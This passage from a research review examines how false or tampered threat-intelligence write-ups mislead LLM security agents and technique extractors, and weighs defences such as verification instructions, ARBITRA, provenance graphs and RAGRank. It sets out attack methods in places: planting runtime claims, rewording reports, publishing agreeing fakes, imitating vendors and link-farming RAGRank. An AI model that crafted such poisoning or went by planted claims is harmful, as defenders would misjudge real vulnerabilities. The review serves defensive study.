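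Other people filled the gap with supposed exploits that did not work. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the flaw, warned early on 4 December that many of them succeeded only if a developer had deliberately exposed a dangerous function. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, was concerned that they could produce false negatives, because a team that saw one fail on its own server might conclude that the server was safe. Publications and even some vulnerability databases had already cited these exploits.

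A working exploit appeared that afternoon. CISA added the flaw to its list the next morning, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). By noon on 10 December, the security company VulnCheck, which reviews public exploits by hand, had accepted 128 for this flaw and rejected 127. Baines's *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* describes the first wave as almost entirely useless AI-generated code.

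Nothing suggests that anyone published these fakes to mislead defenders, so this isn't a case of poisoning. But an agent searching for a technical explanation on the first day would have found mostly false ones. It would also have found the vendors' advice to update, which was correct from the start. So the fakes were more dangerous to a team asking whether attackers could exploit its server than to one asking whether to install the update.

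### Whether the theory predicts anything

The researchers assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities based partly on whether the agent had adopted the claim, so the result is partly circular. A claim the agent had rejected would have been less likely to end up in level 3. The seven cases are good evidence that agents adopt some false claims, but weak evidence that the three levels explain which ones.

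All seven adopted claims concern both a recent vulnerability and runtime behaviour, while the three well-documented vulnerabilities are older. Opus 4.6 may have rejected the claims about those three because it knew the facts, or because other documents contradicted them. The comparison lacks a recent vulnerability with a false claim that the source code refutes, and an old one with a claim about obscure runtime behaviour that the model doesn't know.

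The "recent" category is also imprecise. The paper lists the SharePoint flaw among those disclosed after the model's training data ended, but CISA's alert about it dates from 20 July 2025, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Opus 4.6. So the model may have seen some early coverage, although a few weeks of news would not necessarily have taught it how the flaw works.

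An independent prediction would require people who had not seen the results to assign the levels. They could check whether the supplied files contradict each claim, then ask the model several times, in separate sessions without the write-up, whether the claim is true. They would record their predictions before anyone ran the agent. Several people should do this separately, since even experts disagree about such judgements. When five annotators independently labelled the same 15 cases for Shi and colleagues, their agreement was 0.667 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

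Such a test could well go against the theory, because a model may follow a text that contradicts what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models did so at least 94% of the time when they were given a single such text and nothing prompted them to recall what they had learned.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, similarly found that models do not always check what they are able to check. They used only false documents that five models with web search had all recognised as misleading. When agents built on three of those models did research with one such document among their sources, on average 54.7% of their reports endorsed its false conclusion, compared with none without the document. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the false documents at the start, and in 85.5%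 when they saw them just before writing the final version.

The three levels may therefore describe which claims an agent could refute more accurately than which claims it will refute. Claims that the code contradicts may be an exception, because security agents already read code as part of their job.

### Newer models and live tests

Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the training cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so their training data can include the React and n8n disclosures of December 2025. If the theory is right, these models will reject some of the seven claims that Opus 4.6 adopted, but will still accept similar claims about flaws disclosed after their cutoff. Repeating the tests on these models would be a fair check of the theory if the researchers first wrote down which claims they expected each model to reject.

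Better access to evidence could help more than newer training data. None of the agents in the study checked the exact version of an installed component or tested how the running system behaved. Level 3 therefore reflects both what was possible and what these agents tried. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some claims may become checkable once agents can run such tests reliably.

Other agents can already sometimes reproduce a known flaw from its description. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, built one that reads the description, writes an exploit and runs it in a test environment. It reproduced 82.9% of the flaws in one benchmark and 54.3% in another. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, adapt the process to the type of flaw and save the test environment with the evidence, so a person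 can check the result.

A successful exploit in a faithful copy of the system shows that the system is vulnerable, even if a write-up describes it as safe. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. At a success rate of 54.3%, an agent would fail to reproduce about 46 of 100 real flaws, and a team that treated each failure as proof of safety would wrongly dismiss all 46. The number could be higher if the agent planned its exploit from the false write-up.

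### Asking the agent what it has verified

The simplest defence in the study was to tell the agent to separate claims it could verify against the available material from those it couldn't, such as claims that depended on runtime behaviour. In five tasks where the false claim was runtime-dependent, its adoption fell from 100% to about zero. The agent marked the claim as unverified and went back to a plan based on the source code.

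Similar instructions have helped less outside security.

| Task | Instruction | Adoption without it | Adoption with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hacking exercises | Separate verified from unverified claims | 100% | About 0% |
| 100 business questions | Verify the evidence | 84% | 69% |
| 100 business questions | Check summaries against the underlying records | 84% | 20% to 21% |
| Research reports | Confirm important claims with primary or independent sources | 60% to 76% | 37% to 57% |

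The specific instructions in *DRNOISE* worked much better than general advice to verify, perhaps because they specified which kind of statement the agent should distrust. But whoever wrote them knew what the attack looked like, so *DRNOISE* treats them as a test of whether the model can recover, not as a fair trial of a defence.

The security agents could also work from the source code alone once they ignored the write-up. With a new flaw in a commercial product, an agent may have neither the code nor a reliable description. The instruction can then stop the agent from treating the claim as fact, but it doesn't help the agent determine whether the system is safe.

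This result also weakens part of the theory. Park and colleagues write that an agent is effectively forced to treat a level 3 claim as plausible. Yet with one extra instruction, the same kind of agent declined to rely on such claims. It couldn't refute them with or without the instruction, so the instruction changed how it treated a claim without evidence.

The instruction may also lead the agent to disregard correct and useful write-ups, because a true claim about runtime behaviour is just as hard to verify as a false one. The published results for the five tasks cover only false write-ups, so they don't show how often this would happen.

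### Comparing several sources

In some of the tests, the agent's collection contained the false write-up but no correct document on the same point. The researchers call this an information monopoly. Agents in these tests consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims. Adoption fell when there was some competing evidence and reached zero when that evidence was strong. The 100% figures therefore apply to cases with no competing evidence.

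The agent adopted the false write-up's claims substantially less often when it had to retrieve and compare several sources and one of them was correct. If none was correct, the agent only had more weak documents to compare.

A correct source is not always enough. In the business questions, GPT-5.4 had true records in every run, but each record gave only part of the answer, while the false summary gave a complete one. When the researchers replaced some of these records with a true report that stated the answer directly, correct answers rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. A vendor's advisory may have the same weakness as the partial records, because it tells readers to install an update but is unlikely to mention that a protection invented by an attacker doesn't exist.

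An attacker who knows about these defences could try to get past the instruction by making a claim about runtime behaviour look as though the code supported it. The attacker could try to get past the comparison by publishing several false texts that agree with one another, or by imitating a vendor's style. Imitating a vendor could also mislead a system that ranks sources by authority. Park and colleagues describe these possibilities but did not test them.

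Repeating a false write-up across several documents may add little to its effect. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues on research reports, adoption of the false content rose only from 54.7% with one false document to 61.0% with three, and was 58.3% with five. But those agents were not told to compare sources. Copies would probably have more influence on an agent that counts how many sources agree.

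### When to leave the decision to a person

Park and colleagues recommend that an agent look for more evidence or ask a person when its plan depends mainly on one claim it can't verify. For a defender, installing the update is usually safer. Davidson recommended updating for React2Shell when he couldn't offer a certain way to tell who was vulnerable.

Following that advice for every flaw would undo much of the benefit of using an agent. In the 75 cases from VEX-Bench, a team that always updated would install 53 unnecessary updates along with the 22 it needed.

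A team could instead automatically accept a "not affected" verdict only if the agent gives a reason that someone can check in the code. In 38 of the 53 unaffected cases, the reason was that the program never reaches the vulnerable function. If the agent identified all 38 correctly, people would have to examine at most the other 15. In practice they would have more to do, because even the best model gave the right verdict and reason in only 78% of all cases.

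This rule also leaves an attacker one way to mislead the agent. The agent can check in the code whether the program calls a certain function, but it usually has to learn from outside sources which function is vulnerable. If a false write-up names the wrong function, the agent can check the code correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

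## Extracting attack techniques from tampered reports

Instead of fabricating a whole report, an attacker can change a few sentences in a genuine one, so that most of it is still true. In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) measured how such changes affect software that lists the attack techniques in a report. Even before tampering, an average of about two-thirds of the techniques listed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were wrong, and planting false claims in the reports raised this to almost three-quarters. For the researchers' own system, also called ARBITRA, the share rose from 28% to 34%.

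### From prose to identifiers

An extractor reads a whole report and returns the ATT&CK identifiers of the techniques the attackers used. A security team can use the list to write detection rules and to find techniques it can't yet detect. A missing technique may leave a gap in those rules, and a false one sends analysts looking for something that never happened.

The extractor usually has to infer the techniques. *AnnoCTR* (Lange, Müller and colleagues, 2024), the collection of annotated reports that Shafee and colleagues also used, gives the example of a sentence about infected computers that contact their controllers and receive orders to download more malware. The sentence describes technique T1105, "Ingress Tool Transfer", but contains none of those words.

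Techniques can also be hard to tell apart. Changing the Windows registry, where Windows keeps its settings, is T1112. If the change makes malware start at login, the technique is T1547.001, the one GreyHeron used. In *SoK*, a review of the field for the USENIX Security conference, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) point out that a single sentence often doesn't show which of the two an attacker intended. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity for Attack Technique Extraction* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who "acquired" administrators' credentials from a server. One expert might read this as copying them from memory (T1003) and another as finding them stored insecurely (T1552).

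People therefore disagree about the right answers. When two people labelled the same documents for Lange and colleagues, the F1 between their lists of techniques was only 54%. The second annotator had no extended training, which probably lowered the figure. Annotators for *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a 20-page guide and a practice round, and their agreement reached 81% on a somewhat different measure. Some of an extractor's apparent errors are probably disagreements of this kind.

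### Results on untouched reports

Büchel and colleagues found more than 40 papers on extracting attack techniques from threat reports, but most of the results were not comparable because researchers had used their own datasets and lists of techniques. They rebuilt the main methods and tested them on the same data. Fine-tuned language models did best when the set of possible techniques was given in advance. When any technique in ATT&CK could occur, as in real use, older rule-based software that searches for telling words and phrases did better. Büchel and colleagues suspect a performance limit that no existing approach can overcome, and they consider none reliable enough for fully automatic use. However, the generative model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, is small, so their ranking may not hold for the largest models.

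Later tests also produced low scores. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), the best of seven open models had an F1 of 0.22. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reached 0.31 on 610 malware reports and beat 11 others.

In one example from She and colleagues, a report on the njRAT malware by the security company Trend Micro covers 21 techniques. A language model found five of them and added three wrong ones. When it also received descriptions of possibly relevant techniques from ATT&CK, it found only three and added 12 wrong ones. The descriptions explained the techniques but were not evidence that njRAT used them. Another system listed an email attachment as the entry point, although Trend Micro had written that it didn't know how the malware arrived.

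Jin and Shin compared several systems on 31 reports from TRAM2, a labelled collection from MITRE, and 34 from AnnoCTR:

| System | TRAM2 precision | TRAM2 recall | TRAM2 F1 | AnnoCTR precision | AnnoCTR recall | AnnoCTR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software from the USENIX review | 0.654 | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0.435 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.510 | 0.401 | 0.575 | 0.653 | 0.598 |
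| GPT-5.5 | 0.335 | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.528 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| ARBITRA | 0.722 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.477 | 0.516 |

At the TRAM2 rates, GPT-5.5 would find about 11 techniques in a report that contains 20, and would also list about 22 false ones. ARBITRA would find about 13 and list five false ones.

The labels may explain part of GPT-5.5's low precision. TRAM2 covers only 50 techniques and sub-techniques, a small part of ATT&CK. Cheng and colleagues also found that the original annotators had overlooked some techniques and labelled others without enough evidence. Correctly finding an overlooked technique counts as a false positive, but a model trained on the collection can learn the annotators' habits.

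### Invented indicators

Extractors also make mistakes with indicators of compromise, which are much easier to recognise than techniques. *CyberThreat-Eval*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, tested four OpenAI models on articles labelled by the company's analysts. Depending on the model, 69% to 88% of the extracted indicators were right, compared with 18% to 35% of the techniques.

In one case, a model took the identifier of a commit (a saved change to a program's source code) and reported it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. The two usually look the same, so a format check would not catch the mistake. An analyst who searched a company's computers for this hash would be looking for a file that doesn't exist. In another case, a model gave the name "Bypass User Account Control" to T1556.004, the identifier of a technique for tampering with logins on network devices. Software can catch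 such a mismatch by looking up the name, but this doesn't establish whether the attackers used the technique.

The researchers' own system checks a model's output against outside databases such as VirusTotal and uses experts' feedback. It raised precision for indicators by two to five percentage points. For techniques, the best model's precision rose from 35% to 42%, but its recall fell from 18% to 16%.

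### Three kinds of tampering

Jin and Shin made three altered versions of the 31 TRAM2 reports. The examples here are invented.

| Tampering | Example in a report on GreyHeron | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| False technique claims | An added sentence says that GreyHeron also steals passwords from browsers | Adds false positives |
| Passages from unrelated reports | Sentences about a different group's malware appear between the paragraphs | Adds false positives |
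| Rewording | "Adds itself to the registry's Run key" becomes "arranges to be active in every session" | Removes true positives |

They assume that the attacker can change a report before the extractor reads it, for instance through a compromised source, but doesn't know how the extractor works. They cite Olympic Destroyer as a precedent, although its makers planted the false evidence in the malware rather than in a report. Unrelated passages can also get into a report by accident when a feed combines reports from several vendors.

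The researchers kept the original labels as the correct answers for all three versions. Unlike most extraction benchmarks, the test therefore penalises software for copying a false claim. But an extractor needs some way to tell that an added sentence is false. Jin and Shin want it to accept a technique only if the report contains evidence of the behaviour, not just an analyst's assertion. An attacker could invent the evidence too, for example a log entry that shows the theft of the passwords.

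Rewording has the opposite problem, because the test can count a correct reading as a miss. If the new sentence no longer shows which technique the attackers used, an extractor is right to leave that technique out, but the test still marks it as missed. The GreyHeron example comes close to this, since malware can stay active between sessions in several ways.

The unrelated passages were probably milder than a real mix-up, because Jin and Shin used only sentences that the annotators had not labeled with any technique.

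### How ARBITRA reaches a decision

ARBITRA first has three language models, which it calls experts, read the whole report and propose techniques. Each has been trained to avoid a different mistake:

- The quoting expert accepts a technique only if it can quote a phrase from the report as evidence.
- The contrasting expert also has to rule out a similar technique.
- The sequence expert reconstructs the order of events before naming techniques, so that it can combine clues from different parts of the report.

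The experts are small, older OpenAI models that Jin and Shin fine-tuned on labelled reports. A newer model had written a reason for each label.

If all three experts propose a technique, ARBITRA accepts it immediately. If only one or two do, the experts argue for and against the claim that the technique is present in the report. Another language model, the orchestrator, sorts the arguments into supports and attacks and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5, and a published formula called DF-QuAD combines this value with the arguments' strengths to produce a score.

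Suppose the experts make two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and one attacking argument with a strength of 0.7:

combined support = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

combined attack = 0.7

score = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55

ARBITRA accepts the technique because the score is above its threshold of 0.5. A score that starts neutral ends above the threshold whenever the combined support is stronger than the combined attack. A team that wants fewer false techniques can raise the threshold, but will miss more real ones.

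Experts can also attack each other's arguments. If one answers the 0.7 attack with a counterargument of strength 0.5, the attack falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the score rises to 0.725. For example, when experts assessed a report on Horabot, a campaign that spread banking malware, the contrasting expert wrongly argued that the report had no evidence of DLL side-loading, in which a legitimate program loads a malicious library. The quoting expert attacked that argument, and the technique passed with a score of 0.912.

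The formula is exact, but the strengths are subjective ratings from one language model. The formula also treats every argument as separate evidence. Suppose both supporting arguments in the example rest on the same planted sentence. ARBITRA counts both and accepts the technique. If it counted only the stronger one, the combined support would be 0.6 and the score 0.45, so it would reject the technique. Antivirus scanners that copy one another's verdicts create the same problem.

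### Precision and recall after tampering

The first table shows precision and the second shows recall. The label-only expert is a model that Jin and Shin trained on the labels without the reasons. It is not part of ARBITRA.

| Precision | Untouched | False claims | Unrelated passages | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.317 | 0.289 | 0.284 | 0.285 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.328 |
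| GPT-5.5 | 0.335 | 0.266 | 0.278 | 0.320 |
| Label-only expert | 0.676 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.655 |
| Quoting expert | 0.605 | 0.543 | 0.502 | 0.633 |
| Contrasting expert | 0.573 | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.536 |
| Sequence expert | 0.662 | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.613 |
| ARBITRA | 0.722 | 0.662 | 0.657 | 0.696 |

| Recall | Untouched | False claims | Unrelated passages | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.284 | 0.251 |
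| GPT-5.4 | 0.510 | 0.461 | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.511 |
| Label-only expert | 0.530 | 0.557 | 0.533 | 0.510 |
| Quoting expert | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.517 | 0.495 |
| Contrasting expert | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.470 | 0.473 |
| Sequence expert | 0.492 | 0.474 | 0.475 | 0.469 |
| ARBITRA | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.545 |

ARBITRA had the highest precision and recall in every column, though its lead in recall over the label-only expert was small for false claims and unrelated passages. Rewording mostly lowered its recall, as intended. But false claims and unrelated passages also lowered its recall, perhaps because they distracted the experts from real techniques.

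Unrelated passages hurt the quoting expert most, lowering its precision by ten points. The expert looks for phrases to quote, and passages from another threat report contain many.

### Whether ARBITRA loses half as much precision

Jin and Shin report that ARBITRA's average loss of precision is roughly half that of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This is true of the loss relative to each system's own starting point, but not of the loss in percentage points:

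| Average loss over the three kinds of tampering | ARBITRA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, relative to the start | 7.0% | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| Precision, in percentage points | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Recall, relative to the start | 12.2% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| Recall, in percentage points | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

GPT-5.5 and ARBITRA lose about the same number of points of precision, but GPT-5.5 starts at less than half of ARBITRA's precision, so its relative loss is much bigger. ARBITRA loses more recall than either model on both measures.

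For an analyst, the number of false techniques may matter more than either measure. In the report with 20 real techniques, planted claims would raise the number of false ones from about 22 to 28 for GPT-5.5 and from about 5 to 6 for ARBITRA. These figures are rough because they apply averages over many reports to a single report. But they suggest that "half" understates ARBITRA's advantage for an analyst who has to check each false technique.

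### Training or argument

The argument stage is ARBITRA's most distinctive feature, but it doesn't seem to be what protects precision. Jin and Shin also tested versions with untrained experts and versions where a single language model decides each disputed technique without argument.

| Experts | Who decides disputed techniques | Precision, untouched | Precision, average after tampering | Relative loss of precision | Recall, untouched | Recall, average after tampering |
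|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Argument | 0.348 | 0.302 | 13.3% | 0.342 | 0.305 |
| Trained | Argument | 0.722 | 0.672 | 7.0% | 0.635 | 0.557 |
| Trained | GPT-4o mini alone | 0.714 | 0.669 | 6.3% | 0.460 | 0.463 |
| Trained | One trained expert alone | 0.720 | 0.687 | 4.6% | 0.422 | 0.393 |

The averages cover all three kinds of tampering. With untrained experts, the argument version lost almost as large a share of its precision as GPT-5.5 did. With trained experts, a single judge's precision was at least as stable as the argument's, and on reports with planted claims it was higher, at 0.698 compared with 0.662. The single judges did much worse on recall because they also rejected many real techniques. The benefit of the argument is therefore that it keeps more of those techniques.

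Checking the extracted techniques is still worthwhile. Cheng and colleagues' system uses a language model to compare each proposed technique with the relevant passage and the ATT&CK definition. Removing this check lowered precision from 82% to 56% on their own untampered reports. They did not test the check on tampered reports.

### When all three experts are wrong

A false technique that all three experts propose is accepted without debate. This is a serious gap, because the experts have similar underlying models and learned from the same reports, so they may well make the same mistakes. An attacker who knew the design could write a false claim that includes a quotable detail, describes a technique clearly distinct from similar ones, and fits the sequence of events. Jin and Shin didn't test this, because their attacker doesn't know the design.

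ARBITRA could also send unanimous proposals through the argument stage. That would take longer, and might not help much if experts who had all accepted a claim produced few arguments against it.

### How far the results apply

Thirty-one reports is a small sample for measuring differences of this size. Average precision would fall by six points if it dropped from perfect to almost zero on two reports and didn't change on the other 29. One report has only two sentences but counts as much as the longest, which has 256. Jin and Shin repeated the test on untouched reports five times, and ARBITRA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.015, which reflects variation between runs but not the effect of which reports were chosen.

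A language model wrote the false claims and the rewordings, and a person who knew the incident might write more convincing ones. The tests also used only one level of each kind of tampering, so they don't show how the damage grows as an attacker tampers more.

The tampering tests also used the collection that suits ARBITRA best, TRAM2, where every technique in the test reports also occurs in the training data. In AnnoCTR, 15.5% of the techniques in the test reports are missing from the training data, as are more than half of the threat groups, which the extractor also has to name. On AnnoCTR, GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, had much higher recall than ARBITRA (0.743 compared with 0.477) and a higher F1 (0.603 compared with 0.516). On a third collection, CTIBench-ATE, ARBITRA's F1 was 0.647 with untrained experts but only 0.360 with experts trained on TRAM2. The training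 that protects precision against tampering therefore seems to make the experts worse at recognising techniques they haven't seen before. A team would have to retrain them as ATT&CK changes, using labelled reports that an attacker hasn't touched.

ARBITRA takes a median of 146 seconds per report, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5. Planted claims could lengthen this by giving the expert models more to debate. The delay matters little when a team processes reports in batches, since Microsoft's analysts estimate that they typically need several hours to analyse the incident in one article. ARBITRA's generated text costs about two cents per report, compared with nearly eight for GPT-5.5, because its experts are cheaper models.

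## Ranking reports by the credibility of their sources

ARBITRA looks for evidence inside a report, but an attacker who controls the text can invent evidence too. Some researchers therefore judge a report by who published it and how other reports relate to it. *RAGRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method that Google first used to rank web pages. In a small test, the system stopped a planted post from convincing a language model that an attacker's new domain was harmless, but it would probably have ranked a true warning about the same domain just as low.

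### Scoring the people who post

Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, scored the credibility of Reddit posts before a threat-intelligence system ingested them. They collected 14,500 posts from forums on security, malware and related subjects. Five graduate students specialising in security labelled a random sample of 2,000 posts as credible or not, with three judging each post. The researchers kept the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough, 953 of them credible and 253 not.

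They combined two models. The first ignored what a post claimed. It used the post's length, age, votes and comments, a trust rating for any website it linked to, and the author's record, such as the age of the account and the points other users had awarded it. The second turned the security terms in a post into a vector and measured its distance from the average credible post and the average non-credible one:

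reputation score = 1 − (distance to credible) / (distance to credible + distance to non-credible)

A post three times as far from the non-credible average as from the credible one scores 0.75.

The test set had about equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would be right half the time. The first model was right 58.0% of the time, the second 66.9%, and the two together 71.5%. The author's record and the reception of the post, which come closest to what people mean by reputation, were therefore not much better than guessing on their own.

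The paper's table of errors has its labels in the wrong cells, but only one arrangement fits the precision and recall it reports:

| | System accepts | System rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Credible (251) | 174 | 77 |
| Not credible (255) | 67 | 188 |

Among the real posts that were labelled, four in five were credible. At these error rates, the system would reject about 290 of the 953 credible posts and fewer than 190 of the non-credible ones. The share of non-credible posts among those it accepted would fall from 21% to 9%. That may be worth losing those credible posts if a false post does much more harm than a missed one, but accepting every post would result in fewer mistakes.

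Even these figures may be too favourable. The researchers left out 794 posts that the students disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge. The second model also seems to have learned from all 1,206 labelled posts, including those used to test it.

Older posts scored higher for credibility, as did posts that linked to well-rated sites such as large newspapers. This is a problem for early warning, because the first post about a flaw is new and may have nothing to link to. An attacker can also easily raise a fake post's score by adding a link to the BBC.

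Khurana and colleagues open with a 2013 attack in which someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. One US share index fell by nearly 1%, a loss of $136.5 billion. A reputation score would probably have missed this attack, because few accounts would have scored higher than the AP's.

### Keeping the source in the graph

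Three of the researchers behind the GPT-2 experiment later worked on a defence for knowledge graphs. In *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs*, Mitra, Piplai and colleagues (2021) stored each report's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it reached the graph, instead of deciding in advance which reports to admit. Every report gets an identifier, and every entity that the software extracts from the report links to that identifier. The report also links to its web address, which links to the publisher, author, date, type and any pages the report drew on.

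For the GreyHeron post, the graph would then also contain facts such as these:

- (GreyHeron, mentioned in, report 17)
- (report 17, has address, the researcher's page)
- (the researcher's page, is type, blog)

An analyst can now exclude blogs from a query. In one of the paper's examples, a query for malware mentioned in after-action reports (security professionals' detailed reviews of an incident) returned Dark Caracal and Pegasus. The same filter would have removed the icon-clicking pattern from the SolarWinds results if the fake article had come from a blog, and it would also have hidden GreyHeron.

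The design attaches the source to entities but not to the relations between them. Suppose a fake blog post claims that the Russian group Cozy Bear is Chinese. Trusted reports mention both Cozy Bear and China, so both entities pass the filter, and the false link between them may pass too. Mitra and colleagues describe older work that avoids this problem by storing the source as a fourth element of each triplet.

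The paper also gives each type of source a preset score, 0.7 for after-action reports and 0.3 for blogs, and calculates other scores from how often an entity occurs in the graph. Neither kind of score is a measured probability that a report is true. It is unclear which preset score a security company's report on its own blog would get. The paper demonstrates the graph on two reports by the security company Lookout but does not test it against fakes.

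Provenance is more clearly useful after someone has found an error. When Koi withdrew its claim about MeetingTV's domain, a team with a provenance graph could have looked up everything that came from Koi's report, including later articles. The links would also have shown that the UAE advisory was a copy, not a second source.

### How RAGRank scores a report

Mitra and colleagues base their scores on the kind of source a report comes from. RAGRank (called AuthRank in a later version) also considers how the rest of the collection relates to the report. Jia and colleagues argue that checks on content are weak in threat intelligence, because there may be no information yet about a new threat and attackers can copy the format and vocabulary of real reports.

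RAGRank adapts PageRank, which treats a link to a web page as a vote for it and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes. Threat reports often lack explicit citations, and a report may cite another only to refute it, so RAGRank infers the links. It first compares the vectors of two texts and keeps the pair only if their similarity exceeds 0.5, which saves computing time. The language model Gemma 2 then rates from 0 to 1 how far the later text continues the discussion in the earlier one. That rating becomes the weight of a link from the later text to the earlier one.

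The researchers expect that a report contradicting an older one won't be linked to it. But they also tell the model to link reports that respond to a limitation of an earlier one, so a rebuttal might sometimes raise the score of the claim it rebuts.

The authority of report *i* in a collection of *n* reports is:

authority(i) = (1 − β) / n + β × sum over all reports j that link to i of [share of j's link weight that goes to i × authority(j)]

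With β set to 0.85, every report starts with the same small amount of authority and passes 85% of its authority to the reports it links to, in proportion to the weights.

RAGRank reduces a report's authority by 1% for each month of age beyond a chosen period, so that old reports do not dominate indefinitely. It then adds the author's credibility, which is the average authority of that author's reports. For a report with several authors, the paper's text describes averaging their credibility, but its formula adds it together, which would let a forger raise a report's score by listing many respected names. Finally, RAGRank rescales the scores so that the lowest in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1.

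When an analyst asks a question, the system fetches the 2*k* passages most similar to it and gives the language model the *k* with the highest authority scores. Jia and colleagues preferred this to adding similarity and authority together, because a very authoritative report on another subject could then displace a relevant one.

### Four reports by hand

Suppose a collection contains four reports about GreyHeron, each by a different author:

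- A, 22 months old, is a security vendor's first analysis of the malware.
- B, 10 months old, is a second vendor's follow-up.
- C, published today, correctly names a new domain that the malware uses.
- D, also published today, is the attacker's claim that this domain is harmless.

B links only to A. C links to A with a weight of 0.4 and to B with a weight of 0.6. D links only to A, so A receives all the authority D passes on, however small the link's weight.

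Nothing links to C or D, so each has only the starting amount:

authority(C) = authority(D) = 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375

authority(B) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.0375 = 0.0566

authority(A) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0566 + 0.4 × 0.0375 + 0.0375) = 0.1303

If reports start to lose authority after 12 months, A loses 10%. Each author has only one report, so the author's credibility equals that report's authority.

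| Report | Authority | After age decay | With author credibility | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first vendor | 0.130 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 1.00 |
| B, second vendor | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.113 | 0.24 |
| C, true and new | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0 |
| D, false and new | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0 |

An analyst asks which domain GreyHeron uses now, and *k* is 2. The first pass fetches all four reports, and the second keeps A and B. This removes both the false report and the only report that contains the answer.

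C scores badly because links run from newer reports to older ones, so a report published today cannot have any incoming links. Age decay hardly changes this, since at 1% a month A would take about six years beyond the first 12 months to fall to C's level of authority. Author credibility helps more. If the second vendor had written C, its final score would rise to 0.06, enough to rank above D but not B.

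An attacker can get links by writing more posts. Suppose a fifth post continues the argument in D and links only to D. D's authority is then 0.0555 and B's is 0.0453, so D moves into second place and reaches the language model, even if D and the new post have the same author. Website operators used the same trick against search engines by creating pages whose only purpose was to link to another page.

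### The tests on real text

Jia and colleagues first tested RAGRank on MS MARCO, a standard set of general questions and web passages, to which earlier researchers had added between one and five false passages per question. RAGRank raised the share of correct answers by about 10 to 15 percentage points in most cases. The dataset has no dates or authors, so this tested only the links, not age decay or author credibility. The language model was also told to prefer passages with high authority, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the re-ranking.

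For threat intelligence, the researchers built a collection of about 300 excerpts from security companies' reports, news articles and Wikipedia. They asked five questions about well-known hacking groups and planted ten false passages for each.

| Question | Correct answer | Planted answer | Best correct source and its score | Best planted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Cozy Bear from? | Russia | China | Wikipedia, 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
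| What kind of organisation is Fancy Bear? | State-sponsored | Independent firm | Wikipedia, 0.89 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Whom does Lazarus attack? | Financial and cryptocurrency targets | Education and open-source software | Wikipedia, 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Crime | Security testing for companies | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A criminal group | A desert spider | A security blog, 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

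The scores separate true from false passages well, but the paper doesn't report how the model answered these five questions without RAGRank. Most of the answers are also old and widely published. A language model would probably identify Cozy Bear as Russian whatever it retrieves, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the ranking helped.

The design can fail when the first pass returns only false passages, as it did for the fourth question. Reordering them could not help, and the model declined to answer because none had much authority. An attacker can fill the whole first pass by writing enough passages that closely match a question. If *k* is 5, that takes only ten passages.

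Wikipedia was the top source for three of the five questions. Anyone can edit most of its articles, and changing one sentence would probably leave nearly all of an article's inferred links in place, since they depend on the whole text. A false sentence would then have the same score as the rest of the article until another editor removed it. Adding one might take less effort than giving a new blog the same authority.

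In a second test, the researchers played an attacker who publishes a blog post calling a domain harmless before using it in a campaign. The post reported that no scanner on VirusTotal flagged the domain, which can easily be true of a domain that nobody has misused yet. Without RAGRank, the post was the closest match to an analyst's question, and the model answered that the domain was benign. The post had an authority score of only 0.05, so RAGRank placed a less similar document with a score of 0.21 above it, and the model answered that it didn't know.

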